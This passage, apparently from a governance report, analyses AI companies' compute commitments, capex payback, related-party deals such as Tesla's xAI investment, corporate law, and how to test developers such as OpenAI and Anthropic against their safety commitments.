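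Anthropic left its total computing commitments blank in its October 2026 prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the named contracts and got $782–807 billion. An earlier draft of the prospectus gave a figure of at least $518 billion with six partners, and Anthropic must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The larger total includes later contracts and mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) therefore warns against treating a similar estimate of $807 billion as a fixed liability.

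It is more useful to know which contracts Anthropic could leave:

| Partner | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
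| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only for a serious breach or capacity not delivered |

Tom's Hardware estimated that these five contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. SpaceXAI accounts for about $37 billion of that. Anthropic could cut the bill to about $66 billion by cancelling that contract. But that is roughly what it would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion, so it would have almost nothing left for salaries and other expenses.

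Anthropic has to grow to keep all five contracts. Partners' fees and marketing take about 19 cents of each dollar of its revenue. To cover $103 billion of computing power, before paying its staff, it therefore needs about $127 billion a year, 1.9 times its third-quarter rate. Revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, and two more quarters of growth at that pace would be enough. But growth was already slowing, from almost 150% in the second quarter.

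Anthropic also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and its listing raised about $79 billion more before fees. Together these would pay the average bill for about two years without any revenue. A sudden collapse is therefore unlikely. A more likely way for shareholders to lose money is that revenue stops growing and Anthropic spends its savings on capacity it can't use profitably.

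Some of the borrowing behind these contracts does not appear as Anthropic's debt on any balance sheet. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. This company owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the organisers reportedly intended to keep the arrangement off the balance sheet. An overseer who looked only for loans to Anthropic would miss this debt, even though Anthropic has to pay the rent that supports it.

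The guarantee also weakens the discipline that Jensen expected from lenders. Lenders have good reason to study Broadcom's finances, but much less reason to ask whether Anthropic needs the chips. Broadcom has a reason to ask, since it would bear most of the loss, but it also earns money when Anthropic expands.

Minimum payments can even encourage expansion. A company that owes interest can save cash by postponing its next project. But Anthropic must pay Google for any shortfall below the minimum use it promised, so it saves nothing by leaving those chips idle. Its leaders will be tempted to train another model with them. These contracts make the next round of chips harder to afford, but they don't slow the use of chips already ordered.

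OpenAI is harder to check because its filing is still confidential. The headline of Chang's article on that filing put OpenAI's "spending web" at $665 billion. Stargate, its best-known project, is a $500 billion plan, but OpenAI expects to share the costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Neither figure shows how much OpenAI itself must pay if demand is lower than expected. Its directors and private investors should ask for the amount, length and exit terms of every contract, including any guarantees it has given its partners' lenders.

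### The revenue the equipment must earn

A payback calculation gives the independent standard that Richardson's comparison with peers lacks. To be worth buying, equipment has to bring in enough revenue each year to cover three costs:

yearly revenue ≥ capex ÷ asset life + running costs + capex × cost of capital

The cost of capital is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years, spends $15 billion a year on electricity, staff and repairs, and has a cost of capital of 10%. It needs $45 billion a year in revenue, made up of $20 billion for the equipment, $15 billion for running costs and $10 billion for investors' returns. If the equipment lasts only three years, its annual cost rises to $33.3 billion, and the company needs about $58 billion a year.

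The formula slightly overstates the cost because it charges 10% on the full $100 billion every year, even after the company has recovered part of the money. Treating the purchase like a loan repaid in equal instalments gives a cost of about $41 billion a year over five years, or $55 billion a year over three. But the formula also leaves out tax and any delay before the equipment starts earning, such as when chips sit ageing while they wait for a building or a power connection.

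In late 2025 about half of Microsoft's capex went on chips and the other half on assets that would last 15 years or more, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). If chips last five years and buildings last 15, $100 billion split this way needs about $38 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026 Microsoft was spending 75% of its capex on short-lived equipment, which raises the figure to about $42 billion. Microsoft now has to earn its money back faster, but it is also spending a smaller share on buildings it might not need.

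The formula also provides a rough test of Amazon's plans. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, projects that the cloud business, AWS, will grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% a year would take annual revenue from its current rate of $184 billion to about $361 billion, an increase of $177 billion. Suppose that Amazon spends $220 billion in 2026 and again in 2027, all on AWS, with running costs in the same proportion as in the example. The extra revenue it needs depends on how long the equipment lasts:

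| What Amazon buys | Extra yearly revenue needed | Is $177 billion enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts five years | $198 billion | No |
| Half lasts five years, half lasts 15 | $169 billion | Yes |
| Half lasts three years, half lasts 15 | $198 billion | No |

Even if Jassy's forecast is right, whether Amazon passes the test depends on how long its chips last. The result is far from conclusive, because some of Amazon's capital spending goes on warehouses or replaces old equipment, and Hargreaves Lansdown expects spending to rise again in 2027. But a director could repeat the calculation with Amazon's internal figures and see how the result changes if growth is 30% instead of 40%.

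Meta is harder to test because it mostly uses its equipment to improve its own advertising and products. If it spends $140 billion in 2026 on equipment that lasts five years, with the same proportion of running costs, it needs $63 billion of extra revenue a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier, equivalent to about $53 billion a year. But some of that growth would have happened without AI, and much of the new equipment has barely begun to generate revenue. Meta says that its newer AI investments "will take longer to generate returns" than those in its core business.

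Adding up the industry's revenue would make the payback look better than it is. Anthropic has promised at least $269 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The cloud companies can treat this as demand for their data centres, but it is a cost to Anthropic, which can pay only if its own customers and investors provide the money. Anyone overseeing a cloud company should therefore separate its sales to AI developers from its other sales. Hargreaves Lansdown says Amazon's customer commitments come from a wide mix of customers, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

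### What investors say

Professional investors have become more worried about overbuilding. Mint reports that Bank of America surveyed 169 people managing $461 billion from 6 to 12 November 2026. A record net 38% said that companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Michael Hartnett, a strategist at the bank, interpreted the answers as a call for companies to pause AI spending. CNA reports that respondents considered an AI bubble the biggest risk to markets.

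"Net" means the share who thought companies were investing too much minus the share who thought they were investing too little. A net 38% could mean that 50% thought too much and 12% too little, with the rest satisfied, so it doesn't show that most investors want less spending. The 52% were making a forecast, and an investor can expect Amazon to cut its capex while thinking the cut would be a mistake.

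The survey is also weak evidence about any particular company. It asked about companies in general, although Microsoft and Meta finance their spending very differently. The respondents may not own shares in the company an overseer is assessing, and their $461 billion is less than a third of Anthropic's value at its listing price. Many answered after weeks of falling technology shares, which could have made them gloomier. On balance, they still held more technology shares than usual, with a net 12% overweight, down from 37% in October. A board that wants its owners' views should ask its largest independent shareholders directly.

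Other professionals were more optimistic. Morgan Stanley's strategists said that AI spending could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk", and Goldman Sachs' strategists expected American shares to rise by 17% in a year. But these forecasts were for whole markets, which can rise even if one company wastes large sums. Both banks were also leading Anthropic's share sale that month, so they had a commercial interest in investors staying enthusiastic about AI.

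### What investors do

Alphabet's shares fell by 8% to 11% in after-hours trading, depending on when reporters checked, when it announced its third-quarter results in October. The fall may not have been a reaction to capital spending. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* notes that Alphabet kept its spending forecast for 2026 unchanged, and the company had already told investors to expect a significant increase in 2027. It also announced disappointing profits, slower growth in advertising and an $8.7 billion loss on its investments, any of which could have caused the fall.

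Alphabet's July results are better evidence. Revenue and earnings both beat analysts' expectations, but the shares dipped after the company raised its capital spending forecast and reported negative free cash flow, according to *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026). Because the other news was good, the dip is more likely to reflect investors' dislike of the spending.

Amazon's shares fell by about 7% after its October results, but its revenue and profit had also missed analysts' forecasts. Microsoft's shares rose by 2.6% after it spent $4.8 billion less than it had predicted, but its cloud revenue had also grown faster than expected. Microsoft said that late deliveries had caused the underspending, so the rise may not show that shareholders were rewarding restraint.

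Meta's shares fell by more than 7% after hours in October 2025 when it announced higher spending, even though revenue had grown by 26% and operating profit was almost 6% above forecasts, according to Mint's *Meta still has a lot to prove in AI race*. Meta also had an unusually large tax bill that quarter, so it is less clear that investors were reacting to the spending. Zuckerberg went ahead despite this sign of disapproval and roughly doubled Meta's capex in 2026. When Meta raised the lower end of its forecast in October 2026, its shares first rose by 3% to 5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Jumps 3% After-Hours After Q3 Revenue Beats Expectations*, but *Meta-Aktie tiefer* (2026) reports that they were lower the next day. Investors seemed less sure than they had been a year earlier that Zuckerberg was wrong to spend more.

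The strongest evidence that investors will support such spending is Anthropic's share sale, held within a week of the Bank of America survey. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78. It had first planned to sell 825 million, and investors asked for several times as many shares as it offered, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). The buyers could read about the computing contracts in the prospectus.

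The buyers, however, were a select group. The shares sold were worth only about 5% of the company, so a small number of enthusiasts could buy them all, and investors who disliked the contracts could stay away. Buyers also had to accept contracts that Anthropic had already signed. Their purchase is good evidence that they thought the shares were worth $83 with those contracts in place, but it doesn't show that they would have approved each contract beforehand or that they would support another $800 billion.

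### The argument that underinvesting is worse

Leaders reply that building too little would cost shareholders more, and recent sales support that argument. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted future revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours*. Amazon's operating margin was the highest in its history, although the company has not yet deducted the full cost of recently bought equipment from its profits.

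Jassy also said in Amazon's results that "there has never been a trillion dollar revenue business" and that Amazon might soon have two. The remark fits Baumol's description of managers who measure success by sales, but a business can be very large and still profitable, so the remark alone isn't evidence of empire building.

Zuckerberg has argued that even overbuilding would be fairly safe, because Meta's core business could "profitably use much more compute than we've been able to throw at it". In the payback example, suppose the $100 billion of equipment costs $45 billion a year and earns $60 billion if demand for new AI products is strong, but only $20 billion if it is weak. The company gains $15 billion a year if demand is strong and loses $25 billion if it is weak, so it should build only if the chance of strong demand is above 62.5%. If its existing business can use the spare equipment,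 raising earnings under weak demand to $35 billion, the loss falls to $10 billion and the chance of strong demand only has to be above 40%.

Losing ground to rivals would strengthen the case for building. If the company would lose $10 billion a year by not having the equipment when demand is strong, the chance of strong demand needed to justify building falls from 62.5% in the original example to 50%. A leader who says that underinvesting is the greater risk should therefore be able to give the board estimates of the chance of strong demand, the loss from building too much and the loss from building too little. The board can then compare these estimates with how last year's forecasts turned out.

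Another test is whether the company has limited its losses if the investment goes badly. Hood told analysts in October 2025 that Microsoft buys chips to match the length of its customers' contracts, which reduces the risk of overinvesting, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. But CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* notes that the company's data-centre leases can last up to 20 years. Anthropic is more exposed, because some of its computing contracts run for seven to ten years while many of its customers pay only for what they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

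Anthropic has good evidence that it underinvested in the past. For each dollar it spent on computing power, it earned 40 cents in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It says customers wanted more than it could supply, and buying extra capacity at short notice usually costs more. In its draft prospectus, it told investors that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

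But customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, and the rest went to free access. Anthropic could have served more customers with the same chips by using less of their capacity to develop its next models. Shareholders may well prefer the choice it made, since future revenue depends on those models. But its shortage of computing power came partly from its leaders' decision about how quickly to make its models more capable, and customer demand alone can't justify that decision.

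## Testing acquisitions and related-party deals

An acquisition is easier to judge than a chip order because it has a seller, a price and an announcement date. It is also an unusually good chance for a leader to enrich himself at shareholders' expense. In a related-party deal, the leader has an interest on both sides and may gain from a price that hurts one of those sides.

An overseer should ask five questions:

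1. Who proposed the deal?
2. Who has an interest on both sides?
3. Who valued the target?
4. Did uninvolved shareholders vote on it, and did their vote bind the board?
5. How did the buyer's share price move?

The answer to the second question determines how strict to be about the others. Suppose a leader owns 20% of the buyer and 50% of the target, and the buyer pays $100 million too much. He loses $20 million as an owner of the buyer but gains $50 million as an owner of the target, for a net gain of $30 million. His gain is the overpayment multiplied by the difference between his two stakes. If he owned more of the buyer than of the target, he would want the buyer to pay too little, and the target's other shareholders would need protection. If the stakes were equal, he would gain nothing from a wrong price, but he might still want the deal because it gave him a bigger company or more control.

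### Tesla's vote on xAI

Elon Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023 while running Tesla, which was developing AI for cars and robots. On 6 November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on whether its board should authorise an investment in xAI. A shareholder had put the question on the ballot, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Tesla Inc*.

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn't Approve of Investment in Musk's xAI* (2025) reports 1.06 billion votes for the proposed investment, 916.3 million against and more than 473 million abstentions. Excluding abstentions, support was 53.6%. But Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which lowered support to 43.3%, so the proposal failed. The vote was only advisory, so the board could still invest. Electrek (2025), a news site often critical of Musk, reported that the board would consider the result.

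The Tesla proposal received about 144 million more votes for than against, and Musk owned far more shares than that. If he voted for it, the other shareholders cast more votes against it than for it. An overseer who wants to know what uninvolved shareholders thought should therefore ask Tesla how he voted.

Some investors who voted against the proposal may have been happy for the board to go ahead with the investment. Glass Lewis (2025), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended rejecting the proposal because it didn't think shareholders should make the decision. It also listed the board's position as "undetermined", which may help explain why the proposal drew more than twice as many abstentions as any other.

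Shareholders also couldn't know the terms, because Tesla didn't agree to them until ten weeks later. The result is therefore weak evidence that shareholders would have refused the actual deal, and even weaker evidence that they endorsed it. A vote on the terms could have shown whether they did. Tesla completed the investment in March 2026 and held its next annual meeting in December.

### What Tesla bought, and why

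On 28 January 2026, Tesla revealed that it was investing $2 billion in xAI (Mathews, 2026, *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*). It had signed the agreement twelve days earlier.

Tesla based its justification on its strategy document, Master Plan Part IV. In the shareholder letter quoted by Capacity, the company said it builds products that "bring AI into the physical world", while xAI develops digital products such as the Grok chatbot. The companies also signed a framework agreement to explore working together. Musk argued that if xAI could speed up Tesla's progress, "then why should we not do that?"

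This is a good argument for working with xAI, but it doesn't explain why Tesla needed to own part of it. The $2 billion bought less than 1% of the company, too little to influence how it was run. A director could have asked what the framework agreement gave Tesla that an ordinary customer contract would not.

The argument also raises the question of why Musk developed this technology outside Tesla. Shareholders sued him in June 2024, alleging that he had breached his duties to Tesla by founding xAI and had moved talent and opportunities to it. The case was still pending when Tesla announced the investment, according to Finviz's *Tesla To Invest $2 Billion In Elon Musk's xAI*. The more useful xAI is to Tesla, the stronger the case for both the investment and the complaint that Tesla should have owned the technology all along.

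xAI was also a large customer. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report, records revenue of $430.1 million from xAI in 2025, mostly from Megapack batteries. Tesla therefore had a commercial reason to keep xAI well funded. But a company that invests in its own customer may get some of its money back as sales, so an overseer should look at Tesla's growth with and without sales to Musk's other companies, especially since his pay award depends partly on Tesla's profits.

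### Who approved the price

Tesla's policy requires its audit committee to approve any transaction above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. The committee considers, among other things, whether the terms are at least as good as those an unconnected party would offer. Pulse 2.0's *Tesla's $2 Billion xAI Bet Comes With A Big Pivot* (2026) reports that Tesla cited a review under this policy and the board's legal duties when it disclosed the $2 billion xAI deal.

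In April 2026 the committee consisted of Robyn Denholm, Joe Gebbia, Jack Hartung and James Murdoch. Tesla classifies all four as independent. But it disclosed that seven directors, including Gebbia, Hartung and Murdoch, or funds connected with them, had made minority investments in companies linked to other directors or doing business with Tesla. The board concluded that these investments weren't large enough to impair anyone's judgment. It may be right, but a shareholder would want to know whether any of the money was in Musk's companies.

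The related-party section of the filing does not mention an independent valuer. Tesla relied instead on other investors' terms, saying in the update quoted by Electrek (2026) that its own were consistent with those others in the same funding round had already accepted. Tesla provided $2 billion of the $20 billion raised, at a valuation of about $230 billion. Other investors included Nvidia, Cisco, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Fidelity.

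The other investors put in nine times as much as Tesla at a similar price, which is decent evidence that Tesla didn't overpay. But Nvidia sells AI chips, so like Amazon with Anthropic, it can profit as a supplier even if the investment loses money. Fidelity invests other people's savings, so its investment is better evidence of what the shares were worth.

### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, 17 days after Tesla signed its agreement to buy xAI shares. The merger agreement turned Tesla's right to buy those shares into a right to buy SpaceX shares, so Tesla received SpaceX shares instead when it completed the purchase on 12 March. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Reportedly Receives Clearance For Turning xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake* mentions a filing with the Federal Trade Commission, one of the American agencies that review mergers.

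The audit committee had assessed an investment in an AI developer, but after the merger Tesla held shares in a company that also launches rockets and runs satellites. An overseer should ask whether the committee knew about the merger when it approved the investment, and whether Tesla could have withdrawn afterwards.

The merger of SpaceX and xAI was a much bigger related-party deal. It valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Mint's *Tesla-SpaceX merger*. Musk ran both companies and neither had publicly traded shares, so there was no market price to check the terms against. If xAI was overvalued, SpaceX's other shareholders lost money to xAI's shareholders.

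SpaceX listed its shares in June at $135 each and raised $75 billion, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Index funds, which hold the shares on a published list, had to buy SpaceX within ten trading days, whether or not their investors supported Musk's plans.

If Tesla bought at the merger's valuation, it got 0.16% of SpaceX for its $2 billion. At SpaceX's early December value of $1.9 trillion, that stake would be worth about $3 billion, less some dilution from new shares. But when SpaceX listed, the research firm Morningstar valued it at only $780 billion, which would put the stake at about $1.2 billion.

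Tesla's shareholders therefore probably have a gain on paper. That is a reason not to regret the investment, but it doesn't show that the committee approved it carefully. An overseer should judge the approval by what the committee knew in January.

### How an event study works

Economists estimate the effect of a deal on share prices with an event study, which compares the buyer's share price with what it would probably have been without the announcement. It has four steps:

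1. Use past returns, such as the previous year's, to estimate how the buyer's shares usually move with the market. Suppose they move 1.2% for each 1% move in the market.
2. Predict the return on the announcement day. If the market falls 0.5%, the buyer's shares should fall by 0.6%.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual return. If the shares fall by 2%, the abnormal return is −2% − (−0.6%) = −1.4%.
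4. Multiply by the buyer's value before the announcement. For a company worth $1,000 billion, the abnormal loss is $14 billion.

The result may still be due to chance. If the buyer's shares typically differ from the prediction by about 1% a day, they will differ by 1.4% or more, in either direction, on roughly one ordinary day in six. The 95% range for the deal's effect would run from a loss of about $34 billion to a gain of about $6 billion. Researchers get clearer results by averaging over hundreds of deals, but an overseer usually has only one to examine.

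An event study also can't separate the deal's effect from that of other news that day, or from the effect of what investors infer about the buyer. If the buyer in the example paid only $5 billion, an overpayment couldn't explain the whole $14 billion, but investors may have expected the leader to make more acquisitions like it. An event study can't distinguish empire building from hubris either.

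Rumours cause the opposite problem. If investors already thought the deal had a 50% chance of happening, half of its effect was in the share price before the announcement, so the full loss would be $28 billion.

The method can't detect the effect of Tesla's investment in xAI. Tesla was worth well over $1 trillion, so losing the whole $2 billion would have cost shareholders less than 0.2%. Tesla also announced the investment on the same day as its quarterly results and the end of two car models.

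### A possible merger of Tesla and SpaceX

The share prices of Tesla and SpaceX have moved much more since October 2026, when Musk confirmed that the companies were discussing a merger. By early December, Tesla's shares had risen about 15% and SpaceX's had fallen about 6%, according to Mint. Based on the company values Mint gives, that is a gain of roughly $220 billion for Tesla and a loss of $120 billion for SpaceX. The obvious interpretation is that investors expect SpaceX to pay a high price for Tesla.

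But these changes took place over about 30 trading days and aren't adjusted for market movements. If Tesla's shares typically move by 3% a day for company-specific reasons, a 15% change over that time isn't unusual. SpaceX also published its quarterly results on the day Musk confirmed the talks.

If the obvious interpretation is right, the financial effect on Musk depends on how his stakes in the two companies compare. He owns about a fifth of Tesla, so moving value there from SpaceX would lose him money if his economic stake in SpaceX were larger than that. He holds 80% of SpaceX's votes, but that isn't a measure of his economic stake. Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026) points out that the merger would give him more power over Tesla's business than he has now, and he might accept a poor price for that control.

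Tesla and SpaceX have each given the merger negotiations to a special committee of directors with its own bankers. Tesla's members are Denholm, Hartung and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, and SpaceX's are Roelof Botha and Randy Glein, according to Singh, in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*. This process is more careful than the one Tesla described for xAI.

Some committee members have connections that shareholders should ask about. Botha was chief financial officer of PayPal, which Musk co-founded. Hartung spent more than 20 years at the restaurant chain Chipotle, where Musk's brother Kimbal has been a director, and Hartung's son-in-law works for Tesla. These connections don't show that either man would favour Musk. Ira Ehrenpreis, who is on neither committee, has a clearer conflict because he sits on both boards. Engadget notes that both companies still list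 him as independent.

Musk has stayed out of the talks because he has an interest on both sides. But SpaceX has said any deal would need his approval, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). The committees therefore know he can veto the result and may avoid terms they expect him to reject.

A merger with SpaceX would need votes in favour from the owners of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares. International Business Times UK's *Musk Says Tesla and SpaceX Have Merger Committees* warns against confusing this with a vote of the unaffiliated shareholders alone. If Musk can vote a fifth of the shares, he needs the support of only 37.5% of the rest, so if every outside share voted, the merger could pass with more than 60% of them opposed. But many shareholders never vote, and under this rule their shares count against the deal. If 70% of the outside shares voted,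 about 54% of those votes would have to be in favour, so the rule could be as strict as a separate outside vote.

As of 3 December the committees had not agreed on terms, and Denholm told shareholders she couldn't guarantee they would. The committees can therefore still make the merger conditional on approval by unaffiliated shareholders in a separate vote. This condition works best if the committees adopt it before they discuss the price, because a leader who knows from the start that these shareholders can reject the deal has more reason to offer them a fair price.

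### When the target serves the buyer's rivals

Most acquisitions don't involve a leader's other companies, so their main dangers are empire building and hubris. Three recent acquisitions share a strategic weakness. Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, in 2026. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion.

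All three targets did business with their buyer's competitors. Google and OpenAI cut back their work with Scale AI after Meta invested, and OpenAI announced plans in August 2026 to end Cursor's access to its models. Nvidia promised to keep Hugging Face open, which may reassure rival chipmakers whose customers use the site.

Suppose a target is worth $10 billion on its own and combining it with the buyer would add $4 billion. If the buyer's rivals take away business worth $6 billion, the target is worth only $8 billion to the buyer, so any price its owners would accept is too high. A board should ask which customers and suppliers would leave, and compare the forecast with what happened after earlier deals.

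The loss matters less if the buyer mainly wants the people. Meta may have cared more about Wang and his colleagues than about Scale AI's customers. In that case, the board should compare the $14.3 billion with the cost of hiring those people directly.

Nasdaq generally requires a buyer's shareholders to vote on an acquisition only if the buyer pays with new shares equal to at least 20% of its existing shares. For a company worth $1.7 trillion, that would be $340 billion of shares. The threshold falls to 5% if a director, officer or large shareholder of the buyer owns at least 5% of the target. Neither rule covers cash purchases, such as Tesla's investment in xAI.

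Shareholder votes would also be a weaker check at Meta and SpaceX than at Nvidia. Zuckerberg and Musk could each carry a vote alone, while Nvidia gives every share one vote, so its other shareholders could reject a deal. Share prices are also a poor test because the buyers are so large. Meta was worth about $1.7 trillion when it invested in Scale AI, so its shares should have fallen by only about 0.8% even if Scale AI had turned out to be worthless. Losing the entire price of Hugging Face would affect Nvidia's shares even less. An overseer of a very large buyer therefore has to rely on the board's forecasts and check them later.

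### Licence-and-hire deals

A large company can get much of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. In a licence-and-hire deal, it pays for a licence to the start-up's technology and hires the founders and key researchers. The start-up remains a separate company, at least on paper, and passes some of the fee to its investors.

Microsoft made a deal of this kind with Inflection in March 2024, reportedly for about $650 million. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for one with Character.AI later that year and $2.4 billion for another with the coding company Windsurf in 2025.

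A licence-and-hire deal can avoid two checks. The target's shareholders often don't get the vote that a merger would give them. American law also requires companies to notify the competition authorities before large purchases of voting shares or assets, but this rule doesn't usually cover a non-exclusive licence or the hiring of employees. Meta's investment in Scale AI had a different structure, but it didn't require automatic notification either, because the 49% stake carried no votes.

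Regulators can still investigate. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger under British law, but then cleared it.

A buyer can have legitimate reasons for choosing this structure. Good researchers may not wait a year for a merger review, and the buyer may have no use for the rest of the business. An overseer should ask whether the buyer would still have chosen a licence if a full acquisition required no vote or review. If not, its leaders chose the structure to avoid scrutiny.

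The price also needs a different test, one that counts the licence fee and the payments to staff together. Suppose a company pays $2 billion for a licence and promises $1 billion to the people it hires. If a similar licence without the staff would cost $200 million, the company is paying $2.8 billion for the people and for keeping them away from rivals. A board that looked only at the licence fee could miss the $1 billion promised to staff, a third of the total cost.

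### How Delaware and Texas treat conflicted deals

Judges normally leave business decisions to directors, even ones that turn out badly. Delaware's courts have traditionally been stricter when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, and have made the defendants prove that both the negotiation and the price were entirely fair.

In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, an energy company that Musk chaired and partly owned, without setting up a special committee. Shareholders sued. In 2022 a Delaware judge ruled for Musk, finding that he had been too involved in the process but that Tesla had paid a fair price. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision the next year.

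A controller could avoid this test by agreeing at the start that an independent committee could refuse the deal and that a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders had to approve it. In 2024 Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that a controller needed both protections to avoid the test in any kind of conflicted deal, not only in a buyout of the other shareholders.

Delaware changed this in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. Since then, any of the following protects a deal:

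| Who has the conflict | Approval that protects the deal | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A director or officer | Disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders | Prove that the deal is fair |
| A controlling shareholder | An independent committee or disinterested shareholders | Prove that the deal is fair |
| A controlling shareholder who takes the company private | An independent committee and disinterested shareholders | Prove that the deal is fair |

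So a controller who isn't taking the company private can now have a committee approve the deal instead of holding a shareholder vote. The committee must have the power to negotiate and to refuse, and its approval must be informed and in good faith. But a deal that satisfies the law this way is no longer good evidence of what shareholders want.

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a controller. A shareholder now qualifies only with a majority of the votes, the right to elect most of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus managerial power over the company. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk, with 21.9% of the votes, controlled Tesla when it granted his 2018 pay award. A leader with that stake would now fall below the one-third threshold. (The state's Supreme Court later restored the award because it thought cancelling it was the wrong remedy.) The amendments also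 strengthened the presumption that listed companies' directors are independent, so a plaintiff who points to old friendships or shared investments needs substantial and specific facts to rebut it.

Supporters of the amendments argued that companies needed more predictable rules and might otherwise leave the state. Tesla had already left for Texas in 2024. Texas law also allows conflicted deals if disinterested directors who know the relevant facts approve them, and a law passed in May 2025 made listed companies' directors and officers much harder to sue. A plaintiff must now prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. A committee that carelessly approved a bad price in good faith would therefore probably not be liable.

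Texas also lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf, and Tesla adopted the full 3%. Based on the 3.75 billion shares Tesla had in January 2026, a plaintiff would need about 113 million, worth some $51 billion at the company's recent value of $1.7 trillion. Only the largest investors could bring such a suit alone. A claim that Tesla overpaid for xAI would normally be this kind of suit, because the loss fell on Tesla.

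Tesla's November 2025 ballot, as listed by Brewin Dolphin, included a proposal to repeal the 3% threshold. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws* reports that shareholders rejected attempts to limit the company's use of Texas law. At the same meeting they supported annual elections for directors against the board's recommendation, so they weren't simply following the board. The votes are fairly good evidence that shareholders accept weaker rights to sue, but they don't show that shareholders endorse any particular deal those rights might have let them challenge.

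The Texas law also lets a listed company ask a court to decide whether the members of a special committee are independent before they approve a conflicted deal. If Tesla did this now, its shareholders would know whether Hartung's connections compromise his independence before voting on a merger.

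## Testing capability growth against safety commitments

Shareholders can compare the price of a deal with what the target is later worth. Safety stakeholders have no such figure and must judge a developer mostly against its promises to them. But developers can word a promise vaguely, or rewrite it just before it applies, so an overseer needs a record that starts before the decision is made.

### Keeping a commitment record

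The record has five entries for each commitment:

1. The exact words, with their date and a saved copy, because developers replace these documents online.
2. The event that should trigger the commitment, such as a test result, a deadline or a break-in.
3. The decision that leaders took, when they took it and what it cost the company.
4. Who objected, whether they had the authority to refuse, and what happened to them afterwards.
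5. Whether leaders kept the rule, waived it or rewrote it first. They waive a rule if they leave the text in place and act against it, with or without announcing an exception.

An overseer should fill in the first two entries in advance, because once a model is finished and customers are waiting, everyone has a reason to interpret vague wording in their own favor.

Anthropic provided a small example in October 2024. In a review of its safety framework's first year, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests for dangerous capabilities three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. The fifth entry would therefore be "waived, then rewritten". The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering it. But a three-day delay doesn't by itself justify three extra months, and someone who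 read only the new policy would have no reason to ask about the change.

### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend).

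*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to 20%. The team received far less through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

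It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the promise as worded. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year. The team existed for about ten months, and by the end of that time it should have received:

- about 17 units, if the promise meant 20% in each of the four years
- about 4 units, if it meant 5% a year
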